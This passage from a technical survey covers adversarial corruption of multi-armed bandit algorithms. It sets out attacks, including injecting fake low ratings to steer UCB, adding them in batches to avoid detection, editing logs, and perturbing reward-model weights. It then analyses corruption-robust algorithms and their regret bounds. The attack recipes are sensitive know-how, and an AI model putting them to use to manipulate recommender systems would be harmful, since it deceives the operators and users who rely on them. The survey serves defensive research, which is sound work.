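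In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) therefore study an attacker who leaves genuine feedback alone and adds a limited number of false records. Each record consists of an arm and a reward within the permitted range, such as one to five stars, and the learner treats it like any other. They measure the corruption from each record as the distance between its reward and the arm's true average. This attacker has more freedom than a strong adversary in one respect, because a false review can be about any restaurant, not only the one the site has just recommended. The attacker still needs to know the algorithm, how often it has chosen each arm and the average reward it has observed for each.

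To attack UCB, the attacker waits until the learner has chosen a rival on the order of log T times, then adds enough records with the lowest possible reward to bring the rival's average a set distance below the target's. UCB counts these records as real observations, so they also shrink the rival's margin of error. Suppose the news site expects a million visitors and has recorded 50 clicks from 100 showings of A. With 500 false non-clicks, A's average falls to 50/600 = 0.08 and its margin to 0.21, so their sum is just below 0.3. B's average plus its margin stays at or above 0.3 as long as B's true click rate is within that margin of its average. In that case the site never shows A again, although the false records amount to only 0.05% of the expected traffic.

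Zeng and colleagues say that an attacker can succeed by changing the ratings by a total of only order √(log T), as with unlimited rewards. But the distance between the rival and the target would have to grow with √(log T), which eventually becomes impossible on a scale with a lowest rating. With a fixed distance, their bound on the total change is of order log T. They also assume that the target's average is well above the lowest rating. The strictest form of this assumption fails for clicks, because the required distance is larger than the whole scale from 0 to 1. But they point out that the attacker needs much less room if the learner already has plenty of data on the target.

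Adding hundreds of bad reviews at once might trigger an alarm, so a second version of the attack adds them in small batches. The pauses are short enough that the learner cannot choose the rival again before the next batch. Zeng and colleagues tested both versions on UCB, with ten arms based on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, 100,000 rounds and batches of five. Under both, UCB chose the target in nearly all rounds after some early exploration. Adding the records gradually took about as much false feedback as adding them all at once, or less. Neither test included a learner that filters suspicious records, so we can't tell from them how well the pauses would hide the attack.

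An attacker may not even need access to the running system. Many sites start a bandit algorithm with past records, and *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can add false records only before the launch. If the target's average rating is well above the lowest rating, on the order of K log T false records are enough to make UCB choose the target in every round after the launch, with high probability.

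A target near the lowest rating is more expensive, because there is little room to push rivals below it. The attacker then has to praise the target as well, although genuine feedback will dilute the praise. To keep the target's average raised by ρ for T rounds takes a number of records proportional to ρT. To keep the rivals below that level takes a number proportional to K log T / ρ². The sum of the two is smallest when the attacker writes twice as many records in praise of the target as against all its rivals together. The total is then of the order of

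T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3),

and *Beyond Reward Suppression* proves that no attack in this setting can do substantially better. Jun and colleagues' advice to lower the rivals and leave the target alone therefore has an exception. This fits the behaviour of some Amazon sellers, who recruit reviewers through private Facebook groups and refund their purchases in return for five stars.

In a test on MovieLens, the target was the film *Glitter*, which received four stars or more in only 11 of 669 ratings. UCB chose it in every round after the launch, in every repetition. But for ten films and a million rounds, the formula gives about 124,000 false records, or one for every eight rounds. The total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but few attackers could produce that many plausible accounts.

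### Bandits that run on logged data

Some systems collect feedback all day and update the algorithm overnight. Liu and Shroff also study an attacker who edits the log just before the update so that the learner will choose the target in the next round. The attacker can calculate the edit with standard optimisation software. In 1,000 simulations with five arms and 1,000 rounds each, the edits always worked. They were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling, where size is the square root of the sum of squares.

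*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) shows that an attacker can target a bandit algorithm without changing the log. Researchers use these algorithms to find the best of several image generators without scoring thousands of images from each. The generators are the arms, and a reward model, a program that rates images, provides the reward. To save money, researchers can run the algorithm on stored images. The attacker knows these images and, before the run begins, slightly changes the reward model's weights, the numbers that determine its ratings.

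In the simplest case, the rating is a weighted sum of d features of the image. To dictate every choice UCB makes after it has tried each arm once, an attacker needs a change to the weights that satisfies (T − K)(K − 1) linear conditions. If d is larger than this number and the features vary in every direction, such a change exists with probability 1. For three generators and 100 rounds, 195 features are enough. With the number of rounds and arms fixed, the size of the change needed shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d as d grows, because having more weights to adjust lets the attacker exploit chance peculiarities of the stored images that have little to do with their quality.

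Hosseini and colleagues tested a less demanding attack, which only keeps UCB away from the best arm, on two public reward models and images from five generators. For about 80% of the prompts, it succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. In a separate test, random changes to the weights had almost no effect, even when they were larger. In simulations, the attack also succeeded every time against an algorithm that Lykouris and colleagues designed to resist corruption. That algorithm's guarantee depends on the total change in the rewards, which can be large because even a small change to the weights affects the rating of every image, so the result doesn't contradict the guarantee. The attack also depends on the order in which the algorithm sees the images, and shuffling the first half of the log before the run made it much less successful.

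## Learning when a limit on the corruption is known

Standard learners are easy to steer because their margins of error allow for chance but not for lies. If the operator can put a limit on the lies, there is a simple remedy. Suppose the news site knows that at most 100 reactions will be false, perhaps because it accepts one reaction per account and can estimate the number of fake accounts. After 1,000 showings of headline A, false reactions can have moved A's average by at most 100/1,000 = 0.1, even if all of them concerned A. In general, a corruption budget of C can move the average of N observations by at most C/N. Lykouris and colleagues add this allowance to the margin of error in active arm elimination, which becomes

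√(log(2KT/δ) / N) + C/N.

The square root accounts for chance, as before. The operator chooses δ, the acceptable probability that chance alone will ever push an average outside its margin. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. The learner drops an arm when its average trails another's by more than the sum of their margins.

The proof that this works has two steps.

1. The best arm survives. Unless the unlucky event of probability δ occurs, each observed average is within its widened margin of the arm's true average. An inferior arm can then never lead the best arm by more than their two margins together, so the learner never drops the best arm.
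2. Bad arms still go. Both parts of the margin shrink as N grows. Once the margins of the best arm and of an arm with gap Δ are below Δ/4, their observed averages differ by more than Δ/2, which exceeds the sum of the margins, and the learner drops the inferior arm.

For the two headlines, with click rates of 0.5 and 0.3, let T = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and C = 100. If the observed difference equals the true gap of 0.2, the site drops B when each margin falls to 0.1. This takes about 1,600 showings of each headline without the allowance and about 3,300 with it.

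In return, the site can withstand the early attack that makes active arm elimination drop A. With the allowance, the attack has to last for 349 showings of each headline instead of 64, and it needs about 420 false reactions instead of about 77, which is far more than the assumed limit of 100.

### What the allowance costs

In 2018, Lykouris and colleagues proved that the regret of this algorithm is at most of the order of

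sum over inferior arms of (log(KT/δ) + C) / Δ.

The division of C by Δ makes corruption look very expensive when arms are hard to tell apart. With C = 100 and a gap of 0.01, it gives 10,000 for a single arm. But the proof is more cautious than it needs to be. It lets the corruption add 6C/Δ² showings of an inferior arm, although C/N already falls to Δ/6 after 6C/Δ showings. Each showing loses Δ, so corruption adds only about 6C to the regret from each inferior arm, whatever its gap. Lykouris and colleagues mention in passing that the gap can be removed from this term. Wang and colleagues, who call the algorithm SE-WR (successive elimination with wide confidence radius), prove a bound of the order of

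(sum over inferior arms of log T / Δ) + KC.

The first term can still be very large if some gaps are tiny. Wang and colleagues therefore add a stopping rule. Once each surviving arm has been shown a set number of times, the survivors are nearly as good as the best arm, so the learner stops dropping arms and shows the survivors in turn until the end. Depending on the stopping point, the regret of this variant, SE-WR-Stop, is of the order of √(KT log T) + KC or √(KT(log T + C)). If the operator knows C, the second bound is never much better than the first unless C is so large that both are useless, but it helps in building learners that don't know C.

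A wider margin makes the learner lose more when there is no corruption. In the example with T = 100,000, the site shows B about 1,700 more times than it would without the allowance, which loses 340 clicks even if every visitor is honest. If the site allows for 1,000 false reactions, it loses about 3,000 clicks in total. If it allows for more than about 4,100, it never gathers enough evidence to drop B, so it shows each headline to half of its visitors and loses 10,000 clicks, the same as if it chose headlines at random.

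Setting the limit too low is worse, because an adversary who exceeds it may cause regret proportional to T. An operator needs only an upper limit on the corruption, not the exact amount. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) confirms this for a more general kind of contextual bandit. An operator who doesn't know a limit could follow Wang and colleagues and set it to √(T/K), which is about 224 for two headlines and 100,000 visitors. The term KC is then √(KT), which is of the same order as the worst-case regret that any learner must expect without corruption. But this setting gives no protection against larger attacks.

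Many algorithms for other bandit problems rely on a known limit in the same way. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) deals with arms on a continuous scale, such as prices, where similar arms have similar rewards. Its learner starts testing a new arm only if no arm already under test covers it with its margin, and the margins include an allowance for C. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) requires evidence before a learner may favour one arm over another, and more evidence when feedback may be false. Di and Gu's recent algorithm also needs C as an input.

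### A fast learner and a slow one

To avoid paying for corruption that never comes, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of active arm elimination, one fast and one slow. Each keeps its own records. In each round,

1. the slow copy chooses the arm with probability 1/C, and otherwise the fast copy does;
2. only the copy that chose the arm records the feedback;
3. if the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too;
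4. if the fast copy has no arms left, the learner shows one that the slow copy has kept.

The fast copy uses ordinary margins, so it settles quickly but is easy to trick. The slow copy is harder to trick because a weak adversary doesn't know which copy will choose next. Each false reaction has a 1/C chance of reaching the slow copy, so it receives at most about one unit of corruption on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, it receives no more than log(1/δ) + 3, which is about 6 for δ = 0.05, however large C is. A small allowance in its margins covers this. Exposing a learner to only a random sample of the rounds is called subsampling.

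If all feedback is honest, the regret of the two copies together is of the usual order, the sum of log(KT/δ)/Δ over the inferior arms, and C does not appear. If there is corruption, the bound rises to the order of

KC × sum over inferior arms of (log(KT/δ))² / Δ.

The factor C appears because a fast copy misled by false feedback can keep showing a bad arm until the slow copy overrides it, and the fast copy makes about C choices for each one the slow copy makes.

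That can take a very long time. Suppose the site has ten million visitors and allows for 1,000 false reactions. If everyone is honest, a single learner with widened margins loses about 3,100 clicks and the two copies lose about 1,000. But if an adversary makes the fast copy drop A at the start, the slow copy needs about 3,000 showings of each headline before it drops B. This takes about six million visitors, because the slow copy chooses in only one round in a thousand. The site loses 1.2 million clicks, compared with about 4,300 if it had used the single learner with widened margins. At these settings, the two copies are the better choice only if the chance of such an attack is below about 1 in 570. Lykouris and colleagues present the two-copy method as preparation for an algorithm that uses many copies of different speeds and does not need to know C.

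Subsampling also fails against a strong adversary. Once the fast copy has dropped A, only the slow copy still shows it, so an adversary who sees the chosen arm can tell which reactions to falsify. In the example with ten million visitors, about 860 false reactions, fewer than the limit of 1,000, are enough to make both copies drop A permanently.

Wang and colleagues tested both defences against a strong adversary over 200,000 rounds, using ten arms whose average rewards ranged from 0.45 to 0.9. With attack budgets of 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000, the two-copy algorithm performed poorly, while the regret of SE-WR and its variants grew more slowly than the number of rounds. The SE-WR result is hard to reconcile with the algorithm's published formula. With C = 9,000, the allowance would still be 9,000/20,000 = 0.45 after each arm had been shown 20,000 times. Two arms would have to differ by more than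 0.9 before the learner dropped one, so it would keep showing all ten in turn until the end. The experiments probably used narrower margins.

### Losses that no learner can avoid

No algorithm can always avoid losses proportional to C, even if it knows C in advance. Suppose one headline always gets a click and the other never does, so the gap is 1. In each of the first C rounds, an adversary deletes the click on the better headline. The two then look identical, so the learner can only guess. If each headline is equally likely to be the better one, any learner loses C/2 clean clicks on average in these rounds. Lykouris and colleagues point out that this holds however well the learner performs on honest feedback. In the coin-toss example of Gupta and colleagues, the adversary swaps the two rewards half the time. This uses half a unit of the budget per round on average, so the attack can last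 for 2C rounds, and the learner loses about C.

A strong adversary can do more damage when there are many arms. Suppose one of K arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the adversary replaces the reward with 0 the first C times the learner chooses the good arm. The learner can't rule out an arm until it has tried that arm more than C times. If the good arm is equally likely to be any of the K, even a learner that tests one arm after another will on average go through half of the bad arms before reaching the good one, and lose about (K − 1)C/2 in clean rewards. With ten arms and C = 100, the loss is about 450.

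A smaller gap doesn't change the total. If the good arm is better by only 0.1, hiding its advantage uses only 0.1 of the adversary's budget each time. The budget therefore lasts for ten times as many choices, but the learner loses only a tenth as much on each wrong choice. Wang and colleagues conclude that a strong adversary can force regret of order KC on any algorithm if T is greater than KC, a result they trace to earlier work on linear bandits. SE-WR's bound therefore can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

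If the learner chooses at random, a weak adversary has to use some of its corruption budget in every round to maintain this deception. The budget runs out after C rounds, by which time the learner has lost at most C.

Gupta and colleagues sketch an algorithm that uses this advantage when C is known. It works in long phases and draws arms at random within each. Suppose a phase has 10,000 rounds, each of ten arms is shown about 1,000 times, and C = 100. A strong adversary can aim all its corruption at one arm and move that arm's average by 100/1,000 = 0.1. A weak adversary can falsify all ten arms in the same 100 rounds, but each arm comes up in only about ten of them, which moves its average by about 0.01. The weak adversary therefore shifts each average by about C divided by the length of the phase, instead of C divided by the number of times the arm is shown. To make a phase longer without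 wasting rounds on bad arms, the learner gives the extra showings to the arm that did best in the previous phase. Apart from logarithmic factors, corruption then adds only order C to the regret, without the factor K. *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Liu, Li and Li, 2021) and *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) achieve this without knowing C.

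### A separate limit for regret in altered rewards

The lower bounds of C and KC apply to regret measured in clean rewards. When regret is measured in altered rewards, a wrong guess between two identical-looking arms adds no regret. For this measure, Lykouris and colleagues prove a different lower bound, which covers only learners whose regret without corruption is at most of order log T / Δ. Their proof relies on the fact that such learners rarely check an arm that looks bad.

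Suppose A's clean click rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.5. The adversary lowers A's rate to 0.4 for the first C rounds and then stops.

1. If A's rate really were 0.4 throughout, the learner would show A only on the order of log T times in total.
2. Divide the run into stretches that each end at three times the round number at which they began, such as rounds 1,000 to 3,000 and 3,000 to 9,000. The number of stretches also grows with log T, so in at least one of them the learner would show A only a handful of times on average. The adversary chooses C so that this stretch runs from round C to round 3C.
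3. In that stretch A's rate is back at 0.6, but a handful of showings may easily fail to reveal it. With a probability that does not shrink as T grows, the learner goes on showing B almost all the time.
4. In the first C rounds, the learner gains at most about 0.1 × C over always showing A, because A's altered rate is lower than B's. In the next 2C rounds it loses about 0.2 × C. After that A remains the better arm, so the learner can't make up the difference, and its regret in altered rewards is at least about 0.1 × C.

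For a fixed gap, the regret is therefore proportional to C. This holds even if the learner knows that the corruption is either zero or C. A weaker version covers learners whose regret without corruption grows slightly faster than log T but slower than (log T)². Neither version covers EXP3, whose regret guarantee is only of order √T even without corruption.

Liu, Li and Li extend the argument to groups of learners that pool their observations, and also derive a bound of order C for clean rewards. Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues had both already given the simpler argument with two identical-looking arms, although Liu, Li and Li write that earlier work had no such bound for clean rewards. The simpler argument does not require the learner to have logarithmic regret.

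## Learning when the amount of corruption is unknown

Few operators know a reliable upper limit on the false feedback they will receive. An agnostic algorithm does not need one. Its regret bound still contains C, but C is now the amount of corruption that actually occurs rather than an assumed limit.

### A race between many copies

Instead of one fast and one slow copy of active arm elimination, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T copies, which they call layers. A site with a million visitors runs about 20 of them. In each round, the learner picks layer 1 with probability 1/2, layer 2 with probability 1/4, and layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). The tiny probability left over goes to layer 1. The other rules are the same as with two copies. When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too. If the chosen layer has no arms left, the learner shows an arm from the fastest layer that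 still has one.

Layer ℓ acts in about one round out of 2^ℓ. Like the slow copy, it therefore receives only about one unit of corruption on average if a weak adversary's budget is at most 2^ℓ. After n showings, the margin in every layer, including the allowance for this corruption, is

√(L/n) + L/n, where L = log(4KT log T / δ).

With C = 1,000, layer 10 is the first safe layer. Nobody has to know this in advance, because the learner runs all the layers.

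Suppose the news site expects a million visitors and sets δ to 0.05, which makes L about 22. An adversary uses about 560 units of corruption to make the first 650 visitors all appear to ignore headline A and click on B. Layer 1 drops A and then shows only B. Layer 2 has received half as much false feedback as layer 1, which is too little to make it drop A. After about 28,000 rounds, it drops B. Layer 1 must then drop B too, which leaves it with no arms, so the learner shows A whenever it picks layer 1. The site loses about 2,700 clicks because of the mistake in layer 1, whereas a single copy with ordinary margins would never recover.

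An adversary with a larger budget can mislead more layers. As with the two copies, the wait for a safe layer to overrule them puts a factor of KC into the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of the order of

sum over inferior arms of (KC × log(KT/δ) + log T) × log(KT/δ) / Δ.

Using layers loses the site extra clicks even when all the feedback is honest, because each layer learns from its own records. In the example, seven layers drop B within a million rounds, each after showing it about 2,600 times. Including the slower layers, the site loses about 4,400 clicks, compared with about 550 for a single copy with ordinary margins.

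### Forgetting old feedback

If all the lies come at the beginning, a simpler defence is to restart active arm elimination from scratch in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as Gupta and colleagues suggest. If an attacker is active only in the first 1,000 rounds, the run that starts in round 1,024 contains no false records. Corruption then adds only about C to the regret, whatever the gaps are.

Their main algorithm, BARBAR, handles lies at any time. The name stands for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse", because the learner never drops an arm for good. It works in epochs and keeps an estimated gap for each arm, which starts at 1. In epoch m, it

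1. plans to show each arm λ / (estimated gap)² times, and adds up these numbers to get the length of the epoch;
2. draws an arm at random in each round, with probabilities in proportion to the planned numbers;
3. calculates each arm's average reward from this epoch alone;
4. subtracts a sixteenth of each arm's old estimated gap from its average and takes the highest result as a cautious estimate of the best reward;
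5. sets each arm's new estimated gap to the difference between this estimate and the arm's average, but never below 2^(−m).

An arm that looks bad gets few showings in the next epoch, but enough to correct a mistake.

Why does corruption now add to the regret instead of multiplying it? Suppose an epoch has N rounds. Because the learner draws arms at random, a weak adversary who uses c units of corruption moves each average by only about c/N. To hide a gap of Δ, they need about Δ × N units. In the next epoch, the learner may then show the inferior arm up to 4N times and lose Δ each time, which makes 4 × Δ × N. That is about four times the corruption the adversary used, however small the gap. The epoch after that relies on new records, so the adversary has to start paying again. Each inferior arm therefore adds regret of order C at most, and the total is of the order of

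KC + sum over inferior arms of log T × log((K/δ) log T) / Δ.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the improvement with gaps of √(K/T), where regret is of order √(KT) even with honest feedback. BARBAR's bound stays at that order, apart from logarithms, until C reaches about √(T/K), or 316 for ten arms and a million rounds. The bound for the multi-layer race gets worse from the first few units of corruption.

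The constants are very large, however. The proof sets λ to 1,024 × log((8K/δ) × log₂ T). For two headlines, a million visitors and δ = 0.05, this is about 8,970, so the first epoch alone takes almost 18,000 rounds and shows each headline about equally often. Even with no corrupted feedback, if the observed click rates match the true ones, the estimated gaps of A and B stay equal until the end of the third epoch, after 377,000 rounds. By the end, the site has shown B about 385,000 times and lost 77,000 clicks, compared with 100,000 if it had chosen headlines by coin flip. A real site would have to use much smaller constants, and the guarantee as proven would no longer apply.

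### Removing the factor K

Gupta and colleagues asked whether an agnostic algorithm could replace KC with C, and gave an example in which BARBAR does lose KC. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other K − 1 always give 0. With honest feedback, the learner soon spends nearly all of each epoch on the good arm. The adversary then replaces that arm's reward with 0 for one whole epoch, which uses C units of corruption if the epoch has C rounds. All arms now look equally good, so in the next epoch, which is at least K times as long, the learner shows each bad arm at least C times.

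Hu and Chen prevent this in BARBAT ("Bad Arms get Recourse, Best Arm gets Trust") by fixing the length of each epoch in advance. Arms that look inferior get λ / (estimated gap)² showings as before, and the arm with the best average in the previous epoch gets all the remaining rounds. No inferior-looking arm can take up more than a K-th of the epoch, so together they cost about as much as a single misjudged arm in BARBAR. The trusted arm may be the wrong one, but there is only one such arm, so this mistake also adds regret of order C. Hu and Chen prove a bound of the order of

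C + sum over inferior arms of log T × log(KT) / Δ,

plus a term that depends on K and the smallest gap but not on T. BARBAT doesn't need to know the horizon, and its first epoch for two arms takes about 5,600 rounds.

Hu and Chen present this as the solution to Gupta and colleagues' open problem. But Liu, Wang and Fang credit two 2021 papers with removing the factor K: Liu, Li and Li's paper on groups of learners, and Xu and Li's paper, whose algorithm is called CBARBAR. Hu and Chen's comparison includes Liu, Li and Li's bound, which for a single learner is C + K log² T / Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. BARBAT improves on that bound when the gaps differ, because each arm contributes to BARBAT's bound according to its own gap.

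### One learner for steady and rigged rewards

Other researchers were looking for a single learner with logarithmic regret when click rates are steady and regret of order √(KT) in the rigged casino, without knowing which of the two it faces. They call this a best-of-both-worlds guarantee. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, achieve it up to constant factors. Like EXP3, their algorithm records importance-weighted losses and draws arms at random. In each round it chooses the probabilities p that minimise

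(sum over arms of p(a) × total recorded loss of a) − λ × (sum over arms of √p(a)).

The part with the square roots is a regulariser. It favours spreading the probability over several arms. EXP3 solves a similar problem with a different regulariser, based on the logarithms of the probabilities. In the version in the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), λ is 4√t in round t for losses between 0 and 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

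p(a) = 4t / (total recorded loss of a − x)²,

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the recorded losses reflect the true gap of 0.2, the site shows headline B with a probability of about 0.8% in round 10,000 and 0.01% in round 1,000,000. For large t the probability is close to 4/(Δ²t). Adding this up over all rounds gives on the order of log T / Δ² showings, as with UCB.

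The textbook's regret bounds have large constants. For two headlines and a million visitors, they allow a loss of 32,000 clicks for arbitrary rewards and about 19,000 for steady click rates. Zimmert and Seldin prove bounds with much smaller constants by using a less noisy estimate of losses. In their simulations with average losses near 0.5, Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling and clearly better than UCB and EXP3. They also constructed a problem in which the gaps between arms stay fixed but the general level of rewards changes over time. On that problem, UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF's regret grew only logarithmically.

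The algorithm also tolerates corruption by a weak adversary. Let R be its regret in altered rewards, S its regret in clean rewards, and A the sum of log T / Δ over the inferior arms. Apart from constant factors and minor terms, the guarantee follows from two inequalities:

- R ≤ √(A × S), which holds for this regulariser whatever the rewards are;
- S ≤ R + 2C, because the two kinds of regret differ by at most 2C.

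Without corruption, R and S are equal, so both are at most A. With corruption, combining the inequalities gives R ≤ √(A × (R + 2C)), so R is at most of the order of

A + √(A × C).

Liu, Wang and Fang convert this square-root bound for altered rewards into one for clean rewards. The second inequality adds 2C, which gives a bound on S of the order of A + C. This bound has one fewer factor of log T than BARBAT's and doesn't require the operator to know C.

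The guarantee covers only the average over many runs. Lykouris and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with high probability, because the average can be good even when some runs have heavy losses. Auer and Chiang proved in 2016, according to Zimmert and Seldin, that no algorithm can combine the best possible stochastic regret with the best possible high-probability guarantee for adversarial rewards.

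Regularised methods also have a reputation for being slow, since the learner must solve an optimisation problem in every round. Liu, Wang and Fang measured 1,733 seconds for a run with one such method, compared with less than a second for BARBAR. But in Tsallis-INF the only unknown is the number x, which standard numerical methods can find in a few steps. The long run time probably reflects the software they used more than this algorithm.

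An operator may want to know how much better A is than B, but the usual statistical formulas can fail on data from a bandit algorithm. If a headline has an unlucky start, for example, the learner rarely shows it again and its average stays too low. In *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) add a regulariser to EXP3 that keeps each arm's share of the rounds predictable, which makes standard confidence intervals valid in the long run. This holds even with corruption of up to K × T^β, but the operator has to choose β (below 1/2) beforehand, so the method isn't agnostic. With β = 1/4, two headlines (K) and a million visitors (T), the site can tolerate about 63 false reactions, but it must show each headline in at least 2.2% of rounds, which loses about 4,500 clicks even if nobody lies.

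### Adjusting the probabilities directly

Walton and Denisov developed the SAMBA algorithm, which Liu, Wang and Fang apply to corrupted feedback. SAMBA stores only the current probability of drawing each arm, and the arm with the highest probability is the leader. In each round, the learner draws an arm and observes its reward.

- If the arm is not the leader, its probability p rises by α × p × reward, where α is the step size.
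- If it is the leader, the probability p of every other arm falls by α × p² × reward / (the leader's probability).
- The leader's probability is whatever remains.

On average, the probability p of an arm other than the leader changes by α × p² × (its average reward − the leader's average reward). Once the best arm leads, an inferior arm therefore loses probability, and its p shrinks roughly like 1/(αΔt), which leads to logarithmic regret. Methods that adjust action probabilities in this way to increase the expected reward are called policy-gradient methods.

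A false reaction changes the probabilities once, and later honest reactions push them back. Liu, Wang and Fang show that when the best arm leads, the learner recovers from c units of corruption within about 4c/Δ rounds on average, where Δ is the smallest gap. Their bound on the total regret in clean rewards is of the order of

K log T / Δ + C / Δ.

The experiments compared SAMBA with four other algorithms over 100,000 rounds, using nine arms with average rewards from 0.1 to 0.9. The corruption occurred at the beginning, in the middle or at random times. SAMBA had the lowest regret in most settings, but its advantage shrank as C grew. In a test with ten arms and C = 3,000, its regret was about 1,050, compared with 3,600 for BARBAR, 3,500 for the fast and slow copies and 3,300 for the regularised method. With its published constants, BARBAR's first epoch would have taken most or all of the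 100,000 rounds, so the experiments must have used smaller constants. The results are also erratic. BARBAR's regret with eight arms was 8,800, more than twice its regret with ten. The corruption followed fixed schedules, so the experiments don't show how SAMBA performs against an adversary who adapts to it.

The guarantee also depends on a step size that the operator may be unable to choose. It requires

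α < Δ / (r − Δ),

where r is the average reward of the best arm. Above this limit, the best arm can tend to lose probability while another arm leads, so the learner may settle on the wrong one. For headlines with click rates of 0.5 and 0.3, α has to be below 0.67. For rates of 0.5 and 0.48, it has to be below 0.042. An operator who doesn't know the gap can choose a very small α to be safe, but the regret from each inferior arm then grows like log T / α. SAMBA therefore replaces the need to know C with a need to know something about the gap.

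The corruption term is also larger than BARBAT's. Liu, Wang and Fang call their result asymptotically optimal, but they treat the gap as a constant. With C = 1,000 and a smallest gap Δ of 0.01, their term, C/Δ, is 100,000, while BARBAT's is 1,000. C/Δ may overstate the loss when all inferior arms have the same gap, because each round of recovery then loses at most Δ. The division by Δ matters more when one arm is nearly as good as the best and others are much worse.

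### Against an adversary who sees the choice

All these agnostic algorithms rely on random choice, which does not protect against a strong adversary. Wang and colleagues prove that no agnostic algorithm can offer a comparable guarantee against such an adversary.

Their proof starts from the fact that a strong adversary can cause regret proportional to T with a budget of the order of R, the learner's regret on honest feedback. Suppose an agnostic algorithm had regret of at most

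(log T)^a + C^b

for every C, with some fixed powers a and b. On honest feedback, its regret would be at most (log T)^a. An adversary with a budget of that order could then make its regret proportional to T. But with such a small C, the formula promises regret of the order of (log T)^a + (log T)^(ab), which is far less than T for large T. The promise must therefore be false, however large b is.

This argument does not apply to a learner that knows C, because it can widen its margins in advance. The wider margins make it explore so much longer that it can lose on the order of KC even if no feedback is corrupted. Its R is then large enough that the attack needs more corruption than C allows. A learner that does not know C has the same R whatever the attacker's budget is.

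By the same reasoning, if the regret on honest feedback is of order T^α, with α between 1/2 and 1, the regret bound must reach order T when C is of order T^α. A bound of the form T^α + C^β therefore needs β ≥ 1/α, and one of the form T^α × C^β needs β ≥ 1/α − 1. For α = 1/2, the best possible bounds of these forms are √T + C² and C√T.

Wang and colleagues achieve the first combination with phase elimination. Each phase is twice as long as the one before. In each phase, the learner shows the surviving arms equally often, then drops the bad ones using widened margins and only that phase's records. The learner assumes a limit on corruption that starts at √T/K and later halves with every phase. For two headlines and a million visitors, the limit is 500 in the first ten phases, then 256, 128 and so on, down to 1.

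The assumed limit must eventually fall below the true C, but by then the phases are so long that a small attack can do little harm. If C is 20, the assumed limit first falls below it at about round 33,000. In that phase, the site shows each headline about 16,000 times, so 20 false reactions can move an average by little more than 0.001. Those reactions can make the site drop A only if B's click rate is within about 0.0025 of A's.

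In general, if the assumed limit first falls below C in a phase of L rounds, the learner may lose up to about 2CK/L per round from then on. The number of rounds left is about C × L at most, because the limit halves whenever the phase length doubles. The product is of order KC², and the full regret bound, apart from logarithms, is

√(KT) + KC².

This protects a site only against modest attacks. With two headlines, KC² is 20,000 when C = 100 and reaches 200,000 when C = 316, which is the most a site with a million visitors could lose by always showing B.

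Wang and colleagues also run about log₂ T copies of elimination side by side, assuming corruption limits of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A master algorithm treats the copies as arms and learns which one to follow. Depending on the master, the regret is on the order of √(KC) × T^(2/3) or KC√T. If K is small, the T^(2/3) version has a better bound than phase elimination once C exceeds about T^(4/9), or 460 in a million rounds. It can tolerate stronger attacks because its bound allows more regret on honest feedback. The short proof takes the master's guarantee from earlier work on choosing between algorithms and does not address attacks on the master itself, which also chooses at random. These two bounds therefore deserve more caution than the one for phase elimination.

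### When the clean rewards follow no pattern either

*Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) combines a strong adversary, who sees the learner's choice before corrupting the feedback, with rewards that follow no fixed distribution. In its example, a network must choose a route for its data, and the delays on each route follow no fixed distribution. An attacker detects which route the network is using and floods that route with dummy traffic so that it looks slow.

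Agnostic learners fail here too. Suppose a learner has regret of order √T on every problem with two arms. For any ε between 0 and 1/8, an attacker with a budget of order T^(1/2 + 2ε) can raise the learner's regret to order T^(1 − ε). The proof uses arms with fixed reward distributions, so the result also applies to the news site.

For a known budget, they modify EXP3, which is most vulnerable to a strong adversary when it draws an arm that had a low probability p. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the observed reward before dividing it by p. To decide when a bonus is due, it keeps a reference value q for each arm, which starts at 1 and follows the arm's probability downwards. If the learner draws an arm whose probability p is below q, the bonus is

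γ × (1 − p/q), but at most 1,

where γ is the corruption the operator wants to withstand. The algorithm then lowers q to p, or by a fraction 1/γ if p is even lower. With γ = 100, q = 0.2 and p = 0.199, the bonus is 0.5. With p = 0.1 it is 1, and q falls only to 0.198, so further bonuses can follow.

By the time q has fallen to some low value, the bonuses have added about γ/q to the arm's recorded rewards. An attacker with a budget of γ could have subtracted about the same amount by falsifying rewards at that probability. The bonuses thus keep the attacker from making a good arm look permanently bad. They also stay limited, because an arm earns them only while q is falling. If γ equals C, the regret is at most of the order of

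√(KT log K) + KC log T.

Yang and colleagues count the learner's rewards after corruption and the best arm's rewards before corruption, but the bound has the same order if both are counted before corruption.

They leave open whether knowing that an attacker exists, but not the attacker's budget, would be enough. Wang and colleagues' argument suggests that it would not. The attacker might have almost no budget, so the learner would need low regret even then, and an attacker with a budget of the order of that regret would defeat it.

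### The algorithms compared

In the table, H is the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms and Δ₀ is the smallest gap. The bounds leave out constant factors, minor logarithms and, for BARBAT, the term that does not depend on T.

| Algorithm | Source | Adversary | C known? | Regret measured in | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with widened margins | Wang and colleagues | strong | yes | clean rewards | H log T + KC |
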